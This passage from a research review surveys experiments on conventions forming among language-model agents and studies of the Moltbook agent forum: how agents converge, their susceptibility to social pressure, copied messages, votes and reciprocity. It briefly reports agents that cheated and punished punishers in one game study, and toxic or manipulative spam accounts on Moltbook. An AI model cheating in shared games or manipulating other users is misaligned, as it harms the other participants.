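Suppose ten agents have narrowed their choices to two letters, with six using M and four using Q. An M user has nine possible partners, five of whom use M, so it matches 5 times in 9. A Q user matches 3 times in 9. With the payoffs above, the M user earns about 33 points per encounter on average and the Q user earns zero.

This advantage changes the group only if agents remember more than one encounter. If each agent considered only its last encounter, keeping its letter after a match and switching after a miss, an M user and a Q user who met would trade letters, and the split would stay at six to four. Llama 3.1 behaved almost like this on its second turn, keeping a successful letter 99.4% of the time and dropping an unsuccessful one 97.3% of the time.

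With a longer memory, the lead can grow. Suppose each agent plays whichever letter most of its last five partners used, which is a simpler rule than any the models actually follow. If the split stays at six M users and four Q users while the memories fill up, an M user has a 60% chance of having met mostly M users. A Q user has a 79% chance, because six of its nine possible partners use M. On average, 6 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.79 = 6.8 agents will then play M. The same calculation gives 8.3 when starting from seven M users and 9.4 when starting from eight. Luck can still reverse a lead of six to four in a group this small, but a reversal becomes less likely as the lead grows.

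### Preferences that only groups have

In the standard theory of the game, every letter is equally likely to win, but with language models some letters won far more often than others. In some cases, individual agents already preferred the winning letter. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had any experience, and the populations settled on A as well.

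The more surprising cases had only two letters, M and Q. Asked 10,000 times with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. So did all 40 Llama 3 populations, 36 of the 40 Llama 2 populations, and 26 of the 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations. The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias by itself, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

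Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and in Llama 3.1 they traced it to the third turn. An agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The model favored neither letter when it had no history, but it favored M after failing with both. By the third turn, 56.3% of choices were M, and the feedback described above amplified that lead. The base version of Llama 3.1, which had no instruction tuning, also came to favor one option from a neutral start, so the tuning can't be the only cause.

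Group size also matters. The same team, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, studied its effect in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). Calling a model for every turn in a huge population would be impractical, so they measured each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history, then ran simulated agents that chose words according to those probabilities. This was feasible because an agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters can have only 1,365 different histories.

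In small groups, early chance events often decided which word the group adopted. In larger groups, these events averaged out, and the group adopted the favoured word more often. Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement adopted the favoured word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. The favoured word also differed between models. Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", although individual agents had almost the same preference in all four models.

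Whether this result counts as a norm depends on the definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a norm must be one of several outcomes that a group could have reached from similar starting conditions. By that standard, the 24-agent naming game produces a norm, but the same game with a group above the threshold size doesn't. Lewis's definition of convention is broader, since either "her" or "his" would have worked at any group size. If a norm requires members to correct one another, there is also reason not to call the small-group result a norm. When an agent fails to match its partner, the program deducts 50 points and the partner has no say.

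### How many holdouts overturn a convention

To test how firmly a group holds to its choice once it has agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful encounters on one letter. They then added a committed minority, agents that always play the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that switched the rest of the group to their letter. M is the letter that populations favoured.

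| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Sixteen of 24 is a majority, and the zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The paper compares these figures with a threshold of about 25% in experiments with people. Claude's figure is close to that, but the threshold varies between language models. The Llama 3 row is the least certain because it comes from only three runs, with agents that had a shorter memory of three encounters.

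In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Real networks are more uneven, and Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks with different patterns of links, using the choice tables from the group-size study. On the most uneven network, where a few hubs had many links and most agents had only a handful, the median committed minority needed to flip a convention was 16% when its members were placed at random, 3% when they were the hubs, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest links.

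The winning word depended on the network in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Sparse networks slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve for three of the four models. Llama 3.1 was again the exception, and its favoured words were harder to overturn on networks than in fully mixed groups.

### Recall or interaction

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the naming-game results may not show groups organising themselves. Papers about coordination games are probably in the models' training data, so a model might recognise the game and reproduce what agents in such games are known to do.

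To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what the best move after a success was, and how the game would end. Most models named a coordination game and said to repeat a winning choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the simulation code contains a rule, standard in the naming game, that cuts an agent's word list to the last word that matched, which in their view makes later matches on that word trivial.

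In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had recognised a different game. When the team asked whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, every model answered one opponent in every trial. The advice to lock in the first successful letter is sound against one opponent, but in a population it would prevent agreement because different pairs would lock in different letters. This also answers the complaint about word lists, since a rule that helps one pair agree doesn't explain how 24 agents do. The team added that a memorised script can't explain why committed minorities succeed, why Llama 3.1 drops Q unprompted, or why each model has its own favourites.

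The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because the literature gives no reason for Llama 3.1 to end up on M. It is less convincing about committed minorities, because a model that had learned "match what your partners have been doing lately" from its training data would also switch once enough partners played the other letter. The minority experiments show that the models aren't repeating a fixed script, but they could still be following a remembered strategy. It is also unclear how much the recall theory adds, because the prompt already includes the reward for matching.

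Questioning the models further can't settle this. The useful tests change something that would not affect a remembered result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran several such tests on twelve open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. In the ordinary naming game, ten of them formed conventions, six by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. For the five whose full records survived, all of the first twenty pairings matched, always on the first name in the list, which looked like agreement without any interaction.

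But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models still agreed on a single name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. A simple simulation of the classical game takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The models therefore share a preference for certain names, which speeds up agreement, and they settle the remaining differences by interacting. The original experiment had already shuffled its lists, so it doesn't have this flaw.

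Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that agents scored by *not* matching. Conventions still formed, which Bin Tareaf counts as a sign of robustness. The result could just as well support Barrie and Törnberg, because agents that keep agreeing when agreement loses them points aren't responding to the game's payoffs.

Barrie and Törnberg suggested inventing a game that no model could have read about. Nobody has done exactly that, but one experiment from October 2026 removes most of the cues.

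### Agreement without a reward

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game without points. They told the agents only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, and they used random strings such as "fmhja" as labels. In each interaction, one agent gives a label and another adds it to its memory of the last 20 labels it has received. Groups still agreed on a label. When all 24 agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and started with empty memories, the winning label varied from run to run. A model might still recognise the setup as a naming game, but it can't have learned from its training data which label would win.

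In the main experiment, a third of the agents ran on a large model, a third on a medium one and a third on a small one, all from the same family. Each agent's memory began full of its own model's label. In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the most capable model's label won most often. With two models and two labels, the larger Claude model's label won 81% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is near chance.

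Their explanation is that capable models exaggerate the majority in their own memory. If 12 of the 20 labels an agent remembers are "fmhja", a weak exaggerator says it somewhat more than 60% of the time and a strong one says it nearly always. Strong exaggerators therefore keep repeating their original label while the others waver. The researchers describe the group with an equation in which a label's growth rate is its share of what agents say, multiplied by the strength *w* of the model that brought it, minus an average over all labels:

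growth rate of label *k* = *w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²

Here *x* is a label's share, and one unit of time is one complete renewal of an agent's memory. The estimated strengths are 3.44 for the large Gemma 4 model, 3.19 for the medium one and 2.52 for the small one. When each label has a third of the group, the average is 1.02, so the large model's label grows at a rate of 0.13, the medium one's grows at 0.05, and the small one's shrinks at 0.18. The large model won 78% of these runs. However, the strengths were estimated from the same runs, which accounts for some of the fit.

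The agents in this experiment had no reason to agree. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern dominates their input, and that tendency is enough to bring a group to a single label. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that agents are following a convention in Lewis's sense, because agents that merely repeat the most common string in their input look the same from outside.

Simple repetition may also explain the results of an earlier study with looser rules. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, put ten identical Llama 2 agents on a grid, with no goal or history, and let them move and message any agent within five squares. One agent used the hashtags "#cooperation" and "#competition" in its first message. Its neighbour started using them too, and so did a third agent that joined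 them later. Agents also spread talk of caves and treasure that did not exist. Takata and colleagues interpret the hashtags as a form of norm formation, but no agent corrected another for leaving them out.

Takata and colleagues focused more on how the agents came to differ. Messages within a cluster became similar, while the agents' private memories diverged. Nine of the ten agents began as the same type on a personality test, but after 100 steps the group spanned five types. The researchers attribute this to social interaction. However, their account of the agents' movements suggests that two agents hardly ever joined a cluster, and those two also changed type. Random variation in what each agent wrote to its own memory could have produced much of the difference.

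### Do agents enforce anything?

Bin Tareaf included a game in which, unlike in the games above, one agent can choose to punish another. Four agents receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a common pool, which pays out to everyone. In one version, an agent can then spend a point to take three from someone else. This option raised contributions in the human experiment used for comparison, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

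Other results are more mixed. Anagnou and Salge review an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to one another and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Donations rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. When the experimenters allowed punishment, the Claude agents used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources. In a study by Horiguchi and colleagues, almost all agents told to be very bold and vengeful ended up cheating in two of ten runs, and they punished those who tried to punish cheats.

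Anagnou and Salge mainly criticise experimenters for nearly always setting the stakes themselves. Agents told to maximise their points will act as though points matter, which reveals little about what they would enforce if left alone. There are hints that models act as though some things matter even without being told so. Bito and colleagues had models vote in simulated meetings, on questions with no right answer, after the other participants had argued for one side. Five of six models went along with the group more when social pressure was higher, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret. The other participants were only lines of text, so the experiment shows that models are susceptible to social pressure but doesn't show a group of models applying it.

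### What changes on a live platform

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real agent society needs agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. They find the naming-game experiment underdeveloped on objectives and scale. Moltbook has far more agents, and they are much more varied, but it lacks several conditions that made agreement easy in the laboratory.

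Moltbook has no shared payoff. In the naming game, an agent learns after every turn whether it matched and, if it didn't, how many points it lost. An agent that opens a Moltbook post in an unusual way may get fewer votes, more votes or no reaction, and it can't tell whether the opening was the reason. The experiment without points suggests that agents can converge without a payoff, but they did so only because each one kept reading the others' labels.

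Moltbook agents' memory is also less suited to settling on a convention. Agents in the game remember only five encounters, but all five concern the same choice, and the program always includes them in the prompt. A Moltbook agent sees whatever the feed returns on that visit, plus any notes it has saved.

Finally, Moltbook's agents rarely face the same choice repeatedly. They write free text about thousands of subjects, while laboratory agents pick from two or ten options hundreds of times. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the few choices that nearly every post requires, such as how to open, how to refer to one's operator and how to end.

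## Which habits Moltbook's agents came to share

Moltbook's agents greet one another in similar words, paste identical messages, write about losing their memory between sessions, and trade advice about the same software faults. It is much less clear whether they picked up these shared habits from one another, because most studies of Moltbook count habits without tracing how an agent acquired them.

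### What the agents write about

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,136 English-language posts from Moltbook's first week by subject. A program grouped the post titles into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers named and merged into six themes. The team also used two classifiers, models trained to label text, to rate the posts' tone and emotion.

| Theme | Share of posts | Positive in tone | Labelled happy |
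|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| Code and infrastructure | 22.0% | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| Tokens and trading | 18.0% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Greetings and community | 15.7% | 56.2% | 44.2% |
| Security threats | 8.0% | 11.7% | 4.0% |
| Helping humans | 5.4% | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| All posts | 100% | 25.4% | 15.9% |

In a typical greeting, an agent announces that it has "just hatched", adds a lobster emoji, and may name its hardware ("Hello from a Raspberry Pi 4"). Li, Ma and colleagues interpret the emoji and the talk of hatching as costly signals that agents use to prove they belong, but copying an emoji from a lobster-themed site takes no effort. They also write that agents police these norms, but give no example of an agent doing so. One newcomer said its human had told it to find out how the other "moltys" were doing, so operators prompted at least some of this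 sociability.

The classifier labelled 79.9% of posts emotionally neutral, 1.9% fearful and 1.6% angry, with sadness, disgust and surprise each below 0.4%. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that agents are cheerful at first to gain entry and become neutral once the community has accepted them. But they compared different kinds of posts rather than following the same agents over time. Chatbots are also cheerful when they introduce themselves to people, which may be enough to explain the agents' greetings.

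The posts about memory often describe the agents' situation quite accurately. "Every morning I wake up with no memories", wrote one agent that consults its own diary to find out who it is. An OpenClaw agent does begin a new session with only what the software loads from its files, so thousands of agents could arrive at this subject independently. Other posts go beyond describing the agents' circumstances, such as one agent's announcement that it had become "chii" by its own choice, not because its human had named it.

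Estimates of how common such talk is depend heavily on the method. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found identity keywords in 68.1% of distinct messages from the first three and a half days, but the keywords include "think", "feel" and "experience", so a comment that begins "I think" counts. Narrower keywords give a better idea, with about 10% of messages containing "memory" and 6% containing "consciousness".

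Technical posts deal with failed logins, scheduled jobs and conversations that have grown too long for the model. One agent described a task system it had built to "survive context overflow". Others warned about malicious skill files and promoted tools for scanning them. Here too, agents that run the same program will meet the same faults. But agents could also learn more easily from these posts than from any others. A researcher could check for this by looking for one agent's fix in another agent's later work, but not by counting titles. Proposals for languages that agents would use among themselves are rare but recur.

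### Copied messages

Holtz found that 34.1% of 128,906 early posts and comments were exact duplicates. One message beginning "we are drowning in text" appeared 2,623 times, and two versions of an advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency appeared 2,765 times in total. Another template, which begins "this hits different" and would suit almost any post, appeared 1,557 times. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to the seven most common templates, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, or 7.5%.

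Two details count against treating Moltbook's message templates as conventions. First, people usually vary a phrase they pick up from one another, but Moltbook's messages showed hardly any such variation and instead repeated the templates verbatim, as a script would. Among distinct messages, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. Second, Holtz counted messages but not the accounts behind each template, so the 1,557 copies could have come from many agents or from one.

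Li, Ma and colleagues, however, concluded that agents "rarely rely on repetitive or formulaic phrasing". They divided the number of distinct words in each post by its total number of words and got a median of 0.825. That ratio detects repetition only within a post. A message that an account pastes 2,623 times gets the same score every time, so their result is compatible with Holtz's.

Profiles are repetitive too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology and 18.3% as helpers or assistants, while 97.9% never post in a submolt that matches their profile. The researchers attribute the similarity to the underlying models because it persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. This suggests that the instructions weren't the cause, but a convention that agents had learned from one another would also have persisted. The models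 are still the likelier explanation for profiles, since an agent that describes itself on joining has had little chance to read other agents' profiles.

### Whether taking part changed the agents

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) made the most direct attempt to find out whether agents influence one another. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond the agent's own drift and the effects of outside events. Their data include 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February.

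Most of their measures use embeddings. A small language model turns each post into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the posts are unrelated.

#### The site as a whole

To see whether the site's content was drifting, Li, Li and Zhou averaged the vectors of all *N* posts from a day to get its centroid, **c**, and compared the centroids of different days:

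**c**(day) = (1/*N*) Σ **v**(post)

similarity of two days = cos(**c**(day 1), **c**(day 2))

After the first few days, this similarity was close to 1, but the average similarity between individual posts from different days stayed low. The researchers concluded that the site had quickly settled on a stable mix of subjects while its posts remained diverse.

The stability is real, but the rapid approach to it may be partly an effect of the number of posts. Suppose any two posts have an average similarity of *r*, whichever days they come from, and each vector has length 1. The expected similarity between the centroids of two days with *N* posts each is then about

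*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

With *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.82 for days with 40 posts and 0.999 for days with 10,000. Moltbook grew from dozens of posts a day to thousands in its first week, so the centroids would have become more similar even if the agents had kept writing about the same subjects.

The researchers also compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day. Similarity rose for three days and then levelled off, so posts weren't forming ever tighter groups. The early rise has a similar explanation, because a post is more likely to have close matches when there are more posts to compare it with.

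For vocabulary, they tracked every sequence of one to five words that appeared at least twice. A sequence counts as active from the first day it appears to the last:

birth rate = sequences first seen today ÷ sequences active today

death rate = sequences last seen yesterday ÷ sequences active yesterday

The birth rate fell after an initial burst, but neither it nor the death rate approached zero. Li, Li and Zhou took this continual turnover as evidence that the agents' language wasn't converging. The evidence is weak, because new five-word sequences appear constantly wherever people or programs write, and the study has no human forum for comparison. A few phrases could also become fixed while everything around them changed. The record covers only twelve days, so many sequences that seem to have died may just not have reappeared before it ended.

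#### Individual agents

To find out whether agents themselves changed, the researchers took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an early and a late half, and computed a centroid for each:

drift = 1 − cos(**c**(early), **c**(late))

movement toward the centre = cos(**c**(late), **c**(site)) − cos(**c**(early), **c**(site))

Drift was modest, and lowest among the most active agents. These agents appear steadier partly because averaging more posts reduces noise. If an unchanging agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another, the formula above gives a drift of about 0.32 with five posts in each half and 0.04 with fifty.

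Movement toward the site's average content is more informative, because the noise affects both halves equally and should cancel out on average. The typical movement was zero. Agents moved away from the average as often as toward it, and their changes had no common direction. This is good evidence that taking part did not quickly draw agents toward the same subjects.

The next test was whether agents learned from votes. Li, Li and Zhou divided an agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten, and found the centroids of the top and bottom 30% of each block by score. They then measured whether the next block was closer to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones, using the distance *d* = 1 − cosine:

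net progress = [*d*(next, bottom) − *d*(current, bottom)] − [*d*(next, top) − *d*(current, top)]

Net progress adds how far an agent moves away from its unpopular posts to how far it moves towards its popular ones. If its distance from the unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.32 and its distance from the popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its net progress is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. A version of the measure based on word sequences gave the same result. However, many agents may never have looked at the response to their posts. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's checklist didn't tell agents to check replies to their own posts until about 1 March.

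Finally, the researchers tested whether commenting on a post made an agent write more like it. They took up to 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment and 20 from after it, and compared both sets with the post it had commented on:

influence = average similarity afterwards − average similarity before

The result was again centred on zero, and it was much the same for randomly chosen same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and conclude that an agent's model or initial prompt determines how it develops.

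This comparison is much better at detecting when an agent took up the subject of a particular post than when it picked up a habit from the whole feed. A habit from the whole feed also makes the agent's later posts more similar to the random posts, which cancels the effect out. A site-wide convention would probably spread this way. The tests also need long posting histories, which most agents didn't have. The researchers removed posts repeated more than 1,000 times, which probably kept spam from swamping the results but also removed the clearest cases of copying.

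#### Leaders and shared knowledge

Human communities tend to have prominent members whom newcomers soon hear about. Li, Li and Zhou looked for such agents using PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents who themselves receive attention. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they were different agents from day to day.

The researchers then posed as a newcomer and posted 45 questions asking which posts to read, whom to follow and what the community was about. They used three wordings of each question in five submolts. Thirty posts got no comments. Of the other 15, five got comments that mentioned an agent or a post. Only one got valid references, and those didn't agree with one another. An unknown account may be poorly suited to this test, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents with no karma were mostly ignored. Still, the agents that did reply rarely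 gave valid references.

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that a large population and dense interaction aren't enough to produce socialization. Their evidence supports this well for the agents' subject matter in the first twelve days, but it leaves open whether smaller habits spread, such as a way of opening a post. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers 100 days and 3.1 million posts, reaches a compatible conclusion. It attributes the distinct language of different submolts to attraction, meaning that agents that already write alike end up in the same place, so a submolt can have its own style without any agent changing.

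### Who writes as "we agents"

Habits that look common can also come from very few authors. Cha and Kim showed this for posts that speak for AI agents as a group, where a handful of authors wrote most of the strong identity claims. They were testing whether outside events prompt such claims, and found them in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, against 3.0% of ordinary posts. But one author had written 46% of the claims about legal events, and the effect was no longer statistically clear once the analysis accounted for authorship.

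Cha and Kim's data include a small test of whether other agents respond to such language. Posts about outside events got 27% to 60% more comments than ordinary posts, but making a strong claim about agents as a group did not change the number of comments. Cha and Kim had also planned to trace whether distinctive phrases from these posts turned up in other submolts, which would have addressed imitation directly, but they left that analysis out of the paper.

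Posting in general is also concentrated. Over the 15 days studied, the busiest tenth of authors wrote 78.1% of all posts, and one account posted 6,384 times, or about once every three and a half minutes. A phrase that appears in a tenth of Moltbook's posts may therefore come from far fewer than a tenth of its agents.

### Replies that go one way

Agents can adopt one another's habits only if they read one another, and replies give some idea of how much they respond. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 85.6% of threads with comments were flat, meaning that no comment got a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. In 39.5% of the threads, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half the comments. Holtz also found shallow threads in Moltbook's first days, when 93.5% of comments got no reply.

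It is harder to measure whether the comments respond to the posts. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, and open conflict in 0.01%. But a comment such as "thanks, that fixed my scheduler" responds to a post without arguing for or against anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report a vocabulary overlap of only about 3% between comments and the posts above them. This figure is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined, so it is low whenever a short comment follows a long post, even if the comment is relevant.

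The most widely quoted network result is reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. If agent A comments on B and on C, and B comments on A, there are three links. Two of them are returned, so the reciprocity is two thirds. Published figures for Moltbook differ by a factor of six:

| Study | Period (2026) | Links | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 70,145 | 19.7% |
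| Li, Ma and colleagues | to 4 February | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |

The decline in the table probably doesn't come from differences in how researchers measure reciprocity. They can count either links or pairs. In the example, A and B form one mutual pair out of two connected pairs, so counting pairs gives a half instead of two thirds. Holtz's 19.7% would fall to 10.9% if counted this way. But the 18,855 reciprocal pairs that Zerhoudi and colleagues report give 3.3% only if both directions of each pair count, as in Holtz's figure.

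The dates and samples matter more. If a script comments on posts by 1,000 agents and ten comment back, it adds 1,010 links to the network, of which 20, or 2%, are returned. A few such accounts can lower the rate for the whole site, and the four-account comment farm that Li identified posted most of its comments on 5 February, the day after Li, Ma and colleagues' data end. The definition of a link also varies. Li, Ma and colleagues count comments on posts and replies to comments, but only under English-language posts with an identifiable author. Zerhoudi and colleagues include other languages, but their crawler missed some nested replies, where an author would normally answer a commenter.

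All three studies describe their figures as low by human standards, but some of the comparisons are uneven. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter, which is a different measure. It is the share of follower relationships that are mutual, and following someone back takes one click.

### Moltbook beside early Reddit

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's posts and comments up to 31 July with six months of Reddit from 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own communities. Moltbook had about three times as many posts and nearly six times as many comments.

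In groups of three users connected by comments, it was much more common on Moltbook than on Reddit for one user to comment on two others who responded neither to that user nor to each other. Nearly all the other patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which two users answer each other. So uneven baselines alone don't explain the lack of reciprocity on Moltbook.

Few agents stayed long enough to form relationships. Tens of thousands were active for less than two weeks, but only hundreds for three months or more. On Reddit, users were spread fairly evenly across lengths of stay, and those who had been there longest were especially active.

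The researchers also compared what communities wrote about, using embeddings of up to 200 post titles from each. Moltbook's communities were more like one another than Reddit's were, and their content matched their names less closely. Distance was measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a larger number means less similar content. The average distance between two communities was 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit. The distance between a community's name and its content was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit. Both differences between the platforms grew over the six months.

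Earlier studies disagreed about whether submolts keep to their subjects. Li, Ma and colleagues assigned 66% of the first week's posts in m/crypto to tokens and trading, and concluded that agents sort themselves by subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data continue to 9 March, found that cryptocurrency made up only 23% of the same submolt and that 92.5% of the submolts they analysed were broad mixtures. The teams disagree partly because one used six themes and the other thirteen topics. But Di Ciocco and colleagues also found that submolts' contents matched their names less closely over time, so both teams may have described their own period correctly.

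The growing similarity between submolts is compatible with the finding that agents don't converge. Li, Li and Zhou followed individual agents for twelve days, while Di Ciocco and colleagues followed communities for six months, during which most of the agents left. If the agents that remained were more alike than those that left, the submolts would have become more alike even if no agent changed.

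Reddit in 2008 is also an imperfect control. It was mainly a site for sharing links, so many of its titles were headlines from elsewhere, which would make its content more varied. Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge that Moltbook and Reddit differ in historical and technological context. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), another comparison with Reddit, also reports substantial structural differences.

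### A thin imitation or an unfamiliar order

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues regard Moltbook as a copy of a forum's outward form, whose profiles, threads and communities don't serve the purposes they serve for people. Holtz leaves open the possibility that agents have their own social order, which measures designed for human conversation miss.

Li, Ma and colleagues argue for something like the latter. In their view, agents use the site to retrieve information, so they have no reason to return a comment, just as a person who consults a manual doesn't write to its author. They argue that influence goes to useful agents such as MoltReg, which helps others connect to tools. This would explain why a busy network has so little conversation. But they describe DuckBot and Ronin, two of the five most central agents, as focused on community and philosophy,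 which fits the theory poorly. More importantly, they don't show that any agent used what it had read. In their data, an agent that applied a fix without commenting would look the same as one that ignored the post.

Lee and colleagues require an agent society to have four properties, which help to locate the disagreement. Rules and governance are the easiest to establish. A platform has them if it constrains its members and attaches consequences to violations, as Moltbook does with rate limits and deletions. The definition doesn't require members to enforce anything themselves, so a site could meet it without any norms.

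Moltbook's scale and complexity are more doubtful than Lee and colleagues allow. They call it a strong example because its large population posts, comments and votes. But they also say that chatbots serving billions of people don't form a society, because the chatbots don't have lasting relationships or influence one another. The socialization study and the fact that most agents stay only briefly suggest that much of Moltbook is closer to those chatbots. Anyone who sees an unfamiliar order there would have to show that agents influence one another in ways the existing tests have missed.

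Lee and colleagues think public posts can't show whether agents have the remaining two properties, autonomy and individualized objectives. An agent has an individualized objective if it can pursue its own or its user's interests even when they conflict with those of other agents or the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues think most of Moltbook's agents have no such motive and take part because they are following a checklist. If they are right, these agents have few interests for an unfamiliar social order to organise.

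The accounts that posted token-minting messages probably had the clearest objectives. Li, Li and Zhou cite these messages, which followed a common format, as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain. But a script can post such messages without deciding anything. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar case, trading programs that use fixed strategies to pursue their firms' profits, and conclude that any society there consists of the firms. By the same reasoning, any society behind the token-minting accounts consists of their operators. A researcher would need the other agents' prompts and private logs to tell whether the same is true of them, and Moltbook doesn't publish these.

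## How votes and replies reward or correct agents

A shared habit is a norm only if agents correct those who depart from it and the correction has an effect. An agent that dislikes a post can vote it down or criticise it in a reply. Moltbook's owners can also limit or delete posts, but that is enforcement from outside the group. Spammers arrived in the site's second week. Alexander had asked in an early Astral Codex Ten post whether agents could organise against spammers and create a good moderation policy.

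### Votes that almost never go down

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 0.9% of the 1.3 million Moltbook posts they collected up to 9 March had received any downvote. Those posts had 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so 0.6% of votes were negative, compared with the 10–20% they cite as typical for Reddit. They counted 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. Agents did not become more critical later. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, whose data continue to October, found that 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes.

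An agent could still learn from getting few upvotes, but 53.9% of posts got none, and a score of zero could mean either that others disliked the post or that they never saw it. Upvotes also have little to do with what a post contains. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between a post's upvotes and its length, and 0.32 between its upvotes and its number of comments, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a sample of 357 posts about science, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) likewise found that agents tended to upvote posts that already had attention. Apart from those, only philosophical questions got more upvotes, about 1.6 times as many.

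Votes don't punish harmful posting either. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to find the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments. Together these accounts had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One account received 165 of the downvotes, but it still had 36 upvotes for each downvote. The classifier is crude (it rated almost no political content as safe), so some of this material may be harmless.

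Karma is an even worse guide. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 but only four posts. No post in the data has more than 7,858 upvotes, so upvotes on those four posts can't account for the account's karma.

### Votes lag behind discussion

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that agents' votes and comments also relate to each other differently from people's. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow more slowly:

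average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

Ten times as many comments therefore come with about six times as many upvotes, and a hundred times as many comments with about 38 times as many. A general reluctance to vote can't explain this, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion regardless of the number of comments, leaving the exponent at 1.

They tested four other explanations, and none worked:

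- Large discussions might attract more downvotes, but downvotes are too rare to matter.
- Comments might keep arriving after the voting stops. But a day after publication, posts already had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that they had after three days.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors instead of good discussions. Authors with more karma do get more upvotes, but the exponent stays below 1 among authors of similar standing.
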